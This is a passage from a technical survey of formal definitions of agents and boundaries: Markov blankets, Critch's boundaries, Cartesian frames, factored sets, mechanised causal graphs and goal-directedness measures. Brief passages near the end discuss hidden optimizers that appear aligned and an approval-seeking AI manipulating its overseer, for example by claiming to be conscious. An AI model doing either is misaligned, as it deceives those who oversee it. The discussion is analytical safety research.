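However, screening off is symmetric. If the view screens off the intention from the weather, it also screens off the weather from the intention, so the relation does not show which way the influence runs. Garrabrant said that ignoring this direction was a mistake in his own thinking about boundaries, and that Critch's arrows had shown him how much it mattered. When he posted *Boundaries vs Frames*, about a month after writing it, he added that factored sets are wrong because they do not represent "the direction of entanglement".

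Factored sets have an order of time, in which *X* is strictly before *Y* only if the history of *Y* contains all of the history of *X* and more. Over a day, an agent and its surroundings affect each other many times. If we treat each as one variable, their histories may overlap without either containing the other, or may be the same. Neither is then strictly before the other, so we cannot use the order to separate what the agent did to its surroundings from what they did to the agent. Critch can separate the two directions of influence because he divides the day into steps and uses a different measure for each direction. Garrabrant dislikes starting from a fixed sequence of times, but he has no replacement for the two measures.

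### An agent that moves

Markov blankets seem to have trouble with agents that move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents Demski's argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, in a fictional conversation that Demski commented on before publication. His example uses a Bayesian network whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. A grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it surrounds a fixed set of regions. If these include both possible paths, the blanket surrounds some empty air. If they include only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, the blanket misses part of the grasshopper.

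Watching which way the grasshopper hops does not help, because the independence has to hold in the model before we learn the values of its variables. To build the network with a single variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, we would already have to know what the grasshopper is, so we would not need a blanket to find it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow, because Demski had assumed that a blanket must be a set of nodes that cuts a causal graph in two. Wentworth allows any variable that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent, including one calculated from the state of the whole world. "The temperature at the grasshopper's skin" is such a variable, and its definition stays the same wherever the grasshopper goes. He conceded that the simplest version of the theory still lacked an account of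 where the agent is.

Demski changed his mind and added a note saying that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption. He still saw a drawback, because Critch needs a blanket with causal properties to distinguish inputs from outputs, and a variable defined without reference to a causal graph does not automatically have those properties. One reader suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, so that changes to one correspond to changes to the other. Beckers and Halpern define this kind of relation.

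Factored sets suit Wentworth's reply because every question about the elements is already a variable. Suppose the grasshopper lands on the left or right spot, and each spot is light or dark. Its response depends on the light where it lands and on an internal coin toss. The landing side, the light at the left spot, the light at the right spot and the coin are four factors with two values each, so the set has 16 elements.

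"Is it light where the grasshopper is?" is a partition of these elements. Once we know the answer, the response depends only on the coin, so it is orthogonal to the landing side and to the light in both spots, given the answer. This one variable represents the moving boundary. The light at a single spot would not work, because the light on the left has no bearing on what a grasshopper on the right can see.

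Someone still has to think of that partition, and a set of 16 elements has more than ten billion partitions. This may be why Demski, in the fictional conversation, is not satisfied with Garrabrant's theories either. Asked whether another framework might work, he says he sees none at present, and that this includes Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. He doesn't explain why he excludes them, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to finding the right mathematics. He wants a definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He later changed his mind about Markov blankets, but that doesn't resolve his complaint about frames and factored sets.

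### Would a rock qualify?

The approaches start from different things, but none of them excludes a rock.

| Approach | Given at the start | What counts as the boundary | Needs probability? | Does a rock qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's blanket | a Bayesian network and a choice of inside | the smallest set of variables that screens off the inside | yes | yes, if someone chooses it as the inside |
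| Friston's blanket | a physical system and a graph of its interactions | its sensory and active states | yes | yes, if having a blanket is enough |
| Critch's boundary | histories of the world, their probabilities and a division into four parts | the active and passive parts, if little leaks past them | yes | yes, with a trivial decision rule |
| Cartesian frame | worlds, two sets of options and a function | the division between rows and columns | no | yes, if someone lists options for it |
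| Thick frame in a factored set | elements, factors and a choice of inside and outside | a partition that screens off one from the other | no | yes, if someone chooses it as the inside |

A rock has a clear surface, and the sun's heat reaches its middle through that surface. Its boundary may also last much longer than an animal's. One writer who finds blankets useful for thinking about agents suggests requiring a moderate exchange of information with the surroundings, enough to exclude rocks but not so much that the system dissolves into noise. A reader replied that a rock's boundary is not especially robust, since one hammer blow can destroy it. A person hit with a hammer is injured but usually survives, because people act to keep themselves within certain limits.

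Critch's requirement that the system make decisions to preserve itself seems to capture this difference, but he leaves open which kinds of decision rule to allow. The rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock's behaviour very well, and by following it the rock remains the sort of thing the rule describes. Excluding the rock would require a restriction on the rules, which his formulas don't contain.

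Friston's use of blankets has trouble with living things as well as rocks. He holds that a candle flame has no blanket because its particles are always changing, unlike a cell, whose membrane is his standard example of a blanket. A commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues points out that cells also replace their membranes all the time. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, complete replacement takes roughly four to ten minutes. If a blanket has to consist of the same particles throughout, the slime mould has no blanket, even though a rock does. If it only has to keep the same organization, we have to recognize that organization before we can test for a blanket, and the flame might then qualify too.

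This permissiveness matters less for Garrabrant, because he never offered frames as a test for agents. As one reader of *Boundaries vs Frames* pointed out, Garrabrant's language has to be able to describe even a gas at a uniform temperature, while Critch is looking for a condition that any system containing an agent must meet.

### Which histories count

Critch's measures could in principle help with the search, because one can calculate and compare the leakage for many candidate divisions. One reader considered trying this on Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life that contains "gliders", patterns that keep their shape as they move. The reader ran into a difficulty with the distribution *φ*.

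If *φ* includes only histories in which a glider crosses an empty world, almost nothing happens, so many unnatural divisions also leak very little. To single out the glider, *φ* has to include histories in which it meets obstacles and survives them. Somebody then has to decide which obstacles it meets and how likely they are. Cartesian frames require a similar decision, since whoever writes the columns decides what the agent might face.

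The reader concluded that *φ* should come from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires bullets in random directions. If we know those mechanisms, we can change one and see how the system responds without first listing every history.

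## How do they compare with definitions of agents by causal graphs?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

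This definition distinguishes the umbrella carrier from the stone on a muddy slope. The person would stop carrying an umbrella if umbrellas stopped keeping out the rain, but the stone would still roll if rolling downhill led somewhere else. Cartesian frames could not distinguish the two because a frame does not record which option the agent would take, or how that would change if the results were different.

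### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

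The best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| | Cheese on the right 90% of the time | Cheese on the left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse slips 25% of the time | go right | go left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | go left | go right |

An ordinary causal graph of this situation is choice → position → cheese, where "cheese" means whether the mouse gets it. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have the same graph and would behave the same way in the original set-up.

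Kenton and colleagues distinguish the real mouse from the clockwork mouse with a mechanised causal graph. For each ordinary variable, this graph has an extra node that represents the rule setting that variable. Here the extra nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the slip rule (how position depends on choice) and the cheese rule (how getting the cheese depends on position). Each has an arrow to its own variable. The real mouse's graph also has arrows from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the decision rule, because changing either can change what the mouse decides. The clockwork mouse's graph has no arrows between rules.

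The mouse can only adapt to a change it knows about, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice many times. The experimenter changes a mechanism in every round, so that the mouse can learn about the change from earlier rounds. An ordinary variable is changed in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning. For example, lifting the mouse into the left square in that round changes its position but not its decision rule.

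### From experiments to a graph

The first algorithm draws an arrow from one node to another if varying the first, while holding all the other nodes fixed, changes the probabilities of the second. This also works when the arrows between mechanisms form a loop, as they can when two players' best strategies depend on each other.

It then looks for arrows that show what the agent ultimately wants. An arrow from the mechanism of *X* to the mechanism of *Y* is "terminal" if it passes two tests:

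- The mechanism of *Y* still responds to the mechanism of *X* when *X* no longer affects anything else.
- The mechanism of *Y* stops responding when *Y* no longer affects anything else.

The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so the first test doesn't change the mouse's behavior. In the second test, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, so it has no reason to care where the cheese is and stops responding. The arrow from the slip rule fails the first test, because slipping doesn't matter to the mouse if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

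The second algorithm uses these arrows to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Everything else is a chance variable. The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable that matters only as a means to the cheese. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

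A third algorithm goes the other way, from a graph with labelled decisions and utilities to a mechanised graph. It uses a criterion that Koller and Milch published in 2003 for which parts of a game matter to a decision. Suppose, in the umbrella example, that the agent's utility is its comfort, which depends on the weather and on whether it carries an umbrella. An agent that cannot see the weather needs to know how often it rains, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of the weather to its decision rule. If the agent can see the weather, this arrow is absent, because carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains is best however often it rains. In both cases, the rule that determines comfort has an arrow to the decision rule.

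### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and separate agents do not share a utility.
- Agents choose the best available policy after every change to the mechanisms.
- If two policies are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same way.
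- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
- The experimenter can impose any rule on any variable.

The fourth assumption is that only agents pass the test, so the theorem cannot show that everything that passes is an agent. It shows that if agents are the only things that adapt in this way, the experiments will identify them and what they want.

The first assumption rules out some ordinary situations. In one example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to learn by watching, and both want the same outcome. The algorithm finds the right mechanised graph but treats the person and the robot as one agent, because the same utility links all their decisions. In a second example, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's utility but not its own, which depends on what the second agent chooses. The first agent's decision rule still influences its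 own utility, because the second agent takes that rule into account, but the algorithm labels the first agent's choice and utility as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues leave both problems to later work.

The test can also miss an agent that has not noticed a change. Someone who doesn't know that their new umbrella leaks will go on carrying it. A failure to adapt is evidence against agency only if the system had a fair chance to notice the change, and the experimenter has to judge what counts as a fair chance.

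### When the answer depends on the model

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room got cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes.

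The choice of variables matters just as much. In another example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. Three people model this with different variables:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, reading | blueprint | reading | thermometer |
| thermometer, reading | thermometer | reading | none |
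| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer | none |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable. When a model leaves out the real decision, the algorithm can label something that decision affects as the decision, and when a model leaves out the real utility, it can label one of that utility's causes as the utility. If the model contains neither the utility nor any step on the way to it, the algorithm finds no agent. They conclude that a choice of variables "represents a frame in which to model the system", which is close to Garrabrant's view of the line between agent and environment.

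A model can also mislead by leaving out an arrow between mechanisms. An earlier proposal for making recommendation systems safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. The ordinary graph suggested that such a system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if designers train the user model on past behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the system's policy, a dependence that only the mechanised graph shows. The system then adapts to the ways it can influence people, and Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence.

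The number of agents sometimes depends on how detailed the graph is. In actor-critic learning, one part of a program, the actor, chooses an action, and another part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction, and the critic's is an accurate one. The algorithm finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility. If we leave out the critic and its predictions, we get a graph with one agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate, although they do not prove that the simpler one follows from the detailed one.

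### Later definitions and measures

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond supply that argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They use Beckers and Halpern's kind of abstraction, extended to models with agents, to show when several agents in a detailed graph count as one agent in a simpler graph. They also apply the method to voting rules, measuring how far each one turns the voters into a collective agent.

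To do this, Jørgensen and colleagues restate what a single agent is. A mechanism is an agent with a particular utility if it responds rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms, which usually means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility. A rock satisfies this definition if its utility is the same whatever happens, since every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

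This excludes the rock in the pipe, but taken literally it still counts some rocks as agents. Suppose the rule for when a rock rolls depends on how the ground absorbs water. The rock's behaviour then varies with another mechanism, and with a constant utility it counts as a non-trivial agent. The second test in *Discovering Agents* excludes this rock, because the rule would still depend on the ground even if the rolling had no effects.

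MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary variable, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a graded measure of goal-directedness, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in crediting a system with goals if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

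The measure compares two predictions of what the system will do. One is a random guess. The other assumes that the system pursues a given utility with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between *n* options, the score is

E[log *π*\*(choice | what the agent sees)] − log(1/*n*),

where *π*\* is the policy of the second kind that predicts the behaviour best, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

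Suppose the umbrella carrier's choice suits the weather 80% of the time, in both rain and sun. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to the suitable choice, so the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. The second term is log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. An agent that always made the suitable choice would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two scores for a mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% or 100% of the time.

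They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small, windy grid while avoiding a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying.

This measure also depends on the choice of variables. Someone who always carries an umbrella, and lives where rain and sun are equally common, scores zero for matching their umbrella use to the weather but the maximum of 0.69 for having an umbrella. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for aiming at its own actions, so that score is weak evidence of a goal. A system can also score low because the variables don't include what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the system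 has no goals. They add that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as missing. In the meantime, it suggests measuring the difficulty of the tasks that a system completes about half the time. This measure tracks agency through behaviour without identifying what the system is trying to do.

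### Mechanisms and factors

Mechanism nodes are older than *Discovering Agents*. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid drew graphs with an extra node for the parameters of each variable. He acknowledged that these nodes might be linked but did not study the links, so no arrows point to them in his graphs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, introduced mechanised games, in which players' decision rules can depend on one another and on the rest of the game. Kenton and colleagues used this work before its publication but removed the labels for decisions and utilities, because they wanted to discover which variables were which.

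*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes how to build such a graph in two stages. The first stage produces a graph with no arrows between mechanisms. The second adds an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule if the mechanism affects which rule is best.

The graph from the first stage is much like a factored set. In the eight-element umbrella model, the factors *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ are what the agent would do in rain and in sun, and together they make up its policy. If we ignore randomness, the four possible policies are also the possible values of the mechanism node for the umbrella. Both models therefore separate the policy from the act, and in both models the policy and the weather determine whether the agent carries an umbrella.

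The two approaches differ at the second stage. Factors vary independently and nothing informative comes strictly before them, whereas Kenton and colleagues recognize an agent by the arrows that point to its decision rule. They present this dependence as an exception to the common assumption in causality research that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The factors of a factored set always satisfy a version of that assumption, so if a model includes the facts that an agent adapts to, the agent's policy cannot be a factor of that model.

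Suppose we add a factor *K* to the umbrella model for whether umbrellas keep out the rain. If *A*ᵣ is still a factor, it is orthogonal to *K*, so the agent cannot adapt to *K*. To let it adapt, we can replace *A*ᵣ with two new factors: what the agent would do in rain if umbrellas worked, and what it would do in rain if they leaked. *A*ᵣ is then a derived variable whose history contains *K* and both new factors, and *K* is strictly before *A*ᵣ.

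But this would also be true of someone who carries an umbrella out of habit. The history of *A*ᵣ has to cover every element of the model, both those in which the agent would adapt and those in which it would not. The order in time therefore shows only that the agent could adapt.

We could instead build in the agent's actual rule, which is to carry an umbrella in rain exactly when umbrellas work. For the person with the habit, *A*ᵣ then has only one value and an empty history, so the model distinguishes the two people. But for the agent that adapts, *A*ᵣ and *K* are now the same partition. Each is before the other and neither is strictly before, so we can't tell from the model whether the agent responds to the umbrellas or the umbrellas respond to the agent. An experimenter could find out, because handing out leaky umbrellas changes the agent's policy, but persuading the agent to leave a good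 umbrella at home doesn't make the umbrella leak.

If the agent sometimes misjudges its umbrella, a separate factor for the error puts *K* strictly before *A*ᵣ again. But we still can't tell from the order whether the agent responds to *K* because of what the umbrella does for it, since the softness of the ground can also be strictly before a stone's rolling. To apply Kenton's second test, we would also need elements in which carrying an umbrella makes no difference.

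### Variables and experiments

Kenton and colleagues start with a list of variables, as Pearl does, and offer advice but no method for choosing it. A factored set includes every question about its elements, so nobody has to list the variables. Kenton and colleagues also advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. A graph that follows this advice can't contain both a detailed variable and a simplified version of it, but Garrabrant needs both to describe an agent that predicts itself.

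The modeller's choices still affect what a factored set can show. The original eight elements do not record whether umbrellas work, so no partition of them could show that the agent adapts. The choice of elements can therefore hide evidence of an agent, much as the choice of variables can. But it cannot create an agent the way the second thermometer model turns a thermometer into a decision, because the theory does not classify partitions as agents or non-agents.

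The two approaches also need different data. The mouse's graph has six nodes and so 30 ordered pairs, and the simplest version of the first algorithm may have to check each pair under every setting of the other four nodes. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, but assume access to experiments throughout and leave open when one could discover agents by observation alone. With a factored set, one can sometimes infer from records alone that the weather comes before the umbrella, if independence in the data reflects orthogonality. Garrabrant complains that Pearl's method does badly with variables that determine one another, but acknowledges in a footnote that this complaint applies only when no experimental data are available.

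In the AXRP interview, Scott Garrabrant said he hoped to use finite factored sets wherever people now draw graphs of agents. He also said that he still pictured a graph when he worked through one of his examples of inferring time.

### Agency as time travel

Kenton and colleagues think their definition closely matches Garrabrant's older idea that agency is a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past. The mouse chooses before it gets the cheese, but the order is reversed among the mechanisms, where an arrow runs from the cheese rule to the decision rule.

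An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows where this backward arrow comes from. A program repeatedly picks one of several levers and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the first round's lever and reward, and that reward depends on the reward rule. If we leave the first lever and reward out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the reward rule to the second policy. If we then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, we get a graph where the lever affects the reward and the reward rule affects the policy. The program learned from earlier rewards, and the arrow seems to run backwards only because the graph represents all the rounds as one.

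Factored sets left Garrabrant less sure how to define an agent. He told AXRP that he had been trying to work out the real order of time, and once he had such an order, it made less sense to describe agency as time travel. He hoped instead to look for two orders of time that disagree, but a stone can also produce such a disagreement.

In the mechanised graph, a decision comes before its consequence, but the rule for the consequence comes before the rule for the decision. The stone does not produce this more specific kind of disagreement, which also has to disappear when the decision has no consequences. To look for it in a factored set, someone would have to choose which partitions represent the rules and which represent the events they govern. *Discovering Agents* criticizes this same labelling by hand.

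## Which problems of embedded agency do they reach?

*Embedded Agency* divides the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. In decision theory, Garrabrant proved that nothing is both controllable and observable and that several definitions of observation agree. He also proposed ways to untangle causal loops and to test whether a counterfactual has a definite answer. He left open how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it will not take, which is the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. Outside decision theory, his main contribution is a definition of when one agent is part of another.

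### Agents inside agents

Garrabrant and colleagues call one agent a subagent of another if its choices help determine the other's choices. For example, a company, its sales department and a personal assistant can each count as an agent. The assistant may be a subagent of both the sales department and the company, but not of the finance department.

Let *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) be the frame of the whole. Suppose that what the whole does depends on the part's choice *x*, from a set *X*, and on everyone else's choice *y*, from a set *Y*. Write *x* ⋄ *y* for the option in *B* that results. The part's own frame then has the members of *X* as rows and the pairs (*y*, *f*) as columns, with *f* taken from *F*, and each cell contains the world

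*x* • (*y*, *f*) = (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋆ *f*.

An agent is a subagent of the whole if its frame has this form for some *X*, *Y* and ⋄, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. This means the subagent helps decide what the whole does, and its environment includes both the other parts of the whole and the world outside it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a big red button, and the worlds record only whether the button goes down or stays up. As a team, they have two options, pressing and not pressing. Their environment has one column because nobody else can reach the button, so the team controls whether it goes down. From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment:

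| | Bob presses | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | down | down |
| Alice does not | down | up |

Here *X* contains Alice's two choices, *Y* contains Bob's, and *x* ⋄ *y* is "press" unless both leave the button alone. Bob's frame is the same with the names swapped. Each of them can ensure that the button is pressed, but only the team can prevent it, so neither Alice nor Bob controls anything.

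These two frames are not enough to reconstruct the team's frame. Suppose Charlie, who is not on the team, can also press the button. Alice's environment now has four columns, one for each combination of Bob's and Charlie's choices. In three of them the button goes down whatever Alice does, so these columns are identical. If we delete the duplicates, we get the table above, and the same happens to Bob's frame. But the team no longer controls the button, because Charlie might press it.

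The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed. Without Charlie, the row of Alice's frame where she presses contains the worlds "only Alice" and "Alice and Bob". The row of Bob's frame where he does not press contains "only Alice" and "nobody". These rows share only one world, so the two choices together determine the outcome. With Charlie, the corresponding rows share two worlds, "only Alice" and "Alice and Charlie", which shows that someone outside the team also affects the outcome.

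### Commitments and teams

A football player is a subagent of the team. According to Garrabrant's definition, someone who has committed to never doing something is also a subagent, in this case of the person they were before the commitment. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, he argues that we should think of these as one concept, partly because a single short definition covers both. They differ in how the part's choice relates to the options of the whole:

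- After a commitment, *Y* has only one member, so nobody else has a say. The later self faces the same environment as before but has only some of the original rows.
- In a team, every option of the whole results from some combination *x* ⋄ *y*, so the members can together do everything the whole can do.

For example, the umbrella carrier of *C*₂ could commit to ignoring the weather, which deletes the two conditional rows and leaves *C*₁. By contrast, the agent that decides only what to do in rain belongs to a team, and its teammate decides what to do in the sun.

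Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines these two steps. Any subagent can be obtained by having the whole agent commit to some of its options and then taking one member of the team that chooses among them. For example, a company might rule out selling abroad, and its sales manager might share the remaining decisions with the rest of the staff.

A subagent is not always less powerful than the whole. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice and Bob are choosing between cake and pie, and Alice is the leader. She can make the choice herself or leave it to Bob:

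| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team, which chooses cake or pie. If she commits to making the choice herself, her frame loses its third row. Its two columns are then identical, and it is the same as the team's frame. The team is then also a subagent of Alice, so the subagent relation alone does not show which of them is part of the other.

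### Subagents in a factored set

In a factored set, partitions represent the agents. Let *C* be the choice of the smaller agent, *D* the choice of the larger one and *W* the relevant facts about the world. *C* is a subagent of *D* if *D* screens off *C* from *W*, that is, if *C* is orthogonal to *W* given *D*. On the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant gave the example of a large team that has internal discussions but affects the world only through an official channel. Once we know the team's output, we learn nothing more about the world from what one member said in those discussions.

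Suppose the red button rings an alarm if the alarm works. The factors are Alice's choice, Bob's choice and whether the alarm works. *D* is whether the button goes down, and *W* is whether the alarm rings. If the button goes down, the ringing depends only on whether the alarm works, so it is orthogonal to Alice's choice. If the button stays up, Alice did not press it and the alarm is silent, so her choice and the ringing both have empty histories. Alice is therefore a subagent of the team. If *W* also included who pressed the button, *D* would have to include this too, or it would no longer screen off Alice's choice from *W*.

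Screening off is symmetric, so the alarm's ringing is also a subagent of the team, and the "world" it acts on is Alice's choice. The definition for frames lacks this symmetry, and Garrabrant told AXRP that the translation might lose something.

The new definition also allows odd teams. If we combine any two partitions into one, the combined partition screens off each of them from everything else. Alice and the weather therefore form a superagent in the same sense as Alice and Bob do.

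### When a part works against the whole

The worry about subsystem alignment is that an agent's parts may have different aims from the agent. In either formalism, we can represent the survey's money-making subprocess as a subagent of the agent that carries out its plans. But we would represent it the same way if the subprocess shared that agent's goal of saving the world. Neither definition of a subagent includes goals, so neither can express a conflict between them.

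Garrabrant and colleagues would like to ask whether a group's members share its values, how much misaligned members reduce its ability to succeed, and which members are most important to keep aligned. Answering these questions would require adding utilities to the theory.

However, frames can already show what a member could do if its aims were different. Alice can make the button go down on her own, so one disloyal member is enough to defeat a team that wants the button to stay up, and one loyal member is enough for a team that wants it down to succeed.

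Frames could also help with the older philosophical question of whether rational people can form an irrational group. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest giving the group its own frame and judging it by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximizes expected utility. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, the group and its members usually rank the same alternatives, but in a frame the group can have options that none of its members has, such as the red-button team's option of keeping the button up.

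The survey especially emphasizes the risk from parts that nobody intended to create. Any search through a rich enough set of possibilities might find something that is itself an optimizer. If its aim differs slightly from the searcher's, it has a reason to appear aligned. To write a frame for such a part, we would already have to know that it exists and what it can do. Neither formalism provides a way to find it or prevent the search from producing it.

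Garrabrant's own claims here are modest. In a comment about future work under his last post on frames, he calls frames a significant step forward in describing agents within agents, and says it would not surprise him if they helped clarify the concepts behind subsystem alignment.

### Trusting a successor

Robust delegation also involves one agent relying on another, and Garrabrant's early drafts of *Embedded Agency* used the word "subagent" in the titles of both sections. With frames, he can describe a later self either as bound by a commitment or as one member of a team that includes the earlier self. In chess, for example, White after the first move is on a team with the earlier White who chose that move.

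However, a frame represents a commitment only as the deletion of rows, which can happen for other reasons. Someone who vows never to carry an umbrella has the same frame as someone whose only umbrella has blown away. The frame also leaves out what would make a person keep the vow when it rains.

It also does not show why anyone would make a commitment. In the ultimatum game, a responder benefits from committing to reject low offers if the proposer reacts by offering more. Deleting the responder's other policies leaves both of the proposer's offers in the table, and without preferences we cannot infer which one the proposer will make.

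The central problem in robust delegation is how to trust a successor that is more intelligent than its creator. A Cartesian frame lists a player's strategies but not the player's skill in choosing among them, so a beginner and a grandmaster playing White in chess have the same frame. We could represent greater ability by adding rows to the frame for the successor's extra strategies. The original agent would then be a subagent of its successor, because the successor could commit to using only the original strategies. But the frame would still not show whether the successor will use the extra strategies well.

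*Embedded Agency* lists several open problems of this kind. Löb's theorem makes it impossible for an agent that reasons by proof to consistently trust a more powerful reasoner. A successor also has to learn the goals of a less intelligent agent, and those goals may be inconsistent.

The formalisms don't address these problems, because they contain no proofs, beliefs or goals. One could describe a successor that accepts its designer's corrections by deleting every row in which it resists, but this assumes that someone has already found a way to make the successor accept corrections.

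### Models too large for the agent

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds an agent's first-person perspective to a third-person set of all possible worlds. The modeller supplies that set, and the agent does not need to represent it. Factored sets also begin with a complete list of elements. So neither formalism explains how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to model in full.

This starting point is demanding, as the definition of observation in frames shows. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts and can observe ten yes-or-no facts, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For the agent to observe all ten facts, the frame needs a row for every policy that assigns an act to each combination. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such policies, a number with 309 digits.

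An agent that could follow any of these policies would need at least 1,024 bits of memory to store the one it follows. With 20 facts it would need about a million bits, and with 40 about a trillion. A real agent could use a short rule that ignores most of the combinations. But most of the policies would then be unavailable to it, so it would not observe all the facts in Garrabrant's sense.

The theory also leaves out computation. An agent that has not yet worked out whether a large number is prime has to consider both answers, though only one is logically possible. The modeller can include a column for each answer, but the theory has no rule for removing the impossible one as the agent calculates. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Garrabrant calls connecting frames to it "a major open problem".

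The formalisms also leave out most of learning. A sequence of frames can show an agent becoming able to condition on more facts over time, but not how its beliefs should change. Inferring temporal order from data is sometimes possible with factored sets, but it requires a list of distinguishable worlds and enough data to estimate their probabilities. An embedded agent would have to build that list while learning.

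The formalisms help more with another problem on the survey's list, which is how to use models at several levels of detail. A function from detailed worlds to coarse worlds works well when each detailed world corresponds to one coarse world. In an ontological crisis, however, no such function exists for the terms of the agent's goal, so someone has to decide what the goal means in the new model.

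### Attempts to apply them

Others have mostly extended the mathematics. The Alignment Forum's page on *Finite Factored Sets* lists Mayer's posts on infinite spaces and two posts by Magdalena Wache on how factored sets relate to Bayesian networks.

One reader of Garrabrant's last post on frames hoped to use frames to distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. For example, someone who wants above all to be happy might accept wires in their brain that make them feel happy, while someone who wants to help others would not. The reader was not sure whether frames could express this difference.

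AI safety researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger make a similar distinction in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, but they don't build on Garrabrant's frames. They assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment and extend a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. Their model has states of the environment, observations, internal states of the agent, and actions. Four functions connect them:

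- "decide" chooses an action from the agent's internal state;
- "execute" determines how the action changes the environment;
- "observe" determines what the agent then perceives;
- "orient" updates the internal state.

Xu and Hubinger add utility functions and classify agents by what those functions depend on. For a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips, utility depends on the environment, while for "twitch-bot", another of their examples, it depends only on whether the bot twitches.

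An agent can also care about its "decide" function, which is a policy. An AI system that takes whichever action will win the most approval from a human overseer has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves a reward. Xu and Hubinger propose a system that instead adopts the policy the overseer would approve of most. This system has no direct reason to manipulate the overseer, but it could still adopt a policy that only looks safe.

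They acknowledge that boundaries between agents and environments are "part of the map, not the territory". If their proposed system discovered this, it might begin to think of itself as the entire universe. Its preference about its own policy would then become a preference about the state of the environment, and the system would lose its safety advantage. Garrabrant's theory could represent the old and new boundaries as two frames on the same worlds. But since frames contain no utilities, they would not show how the system's goal had changed.

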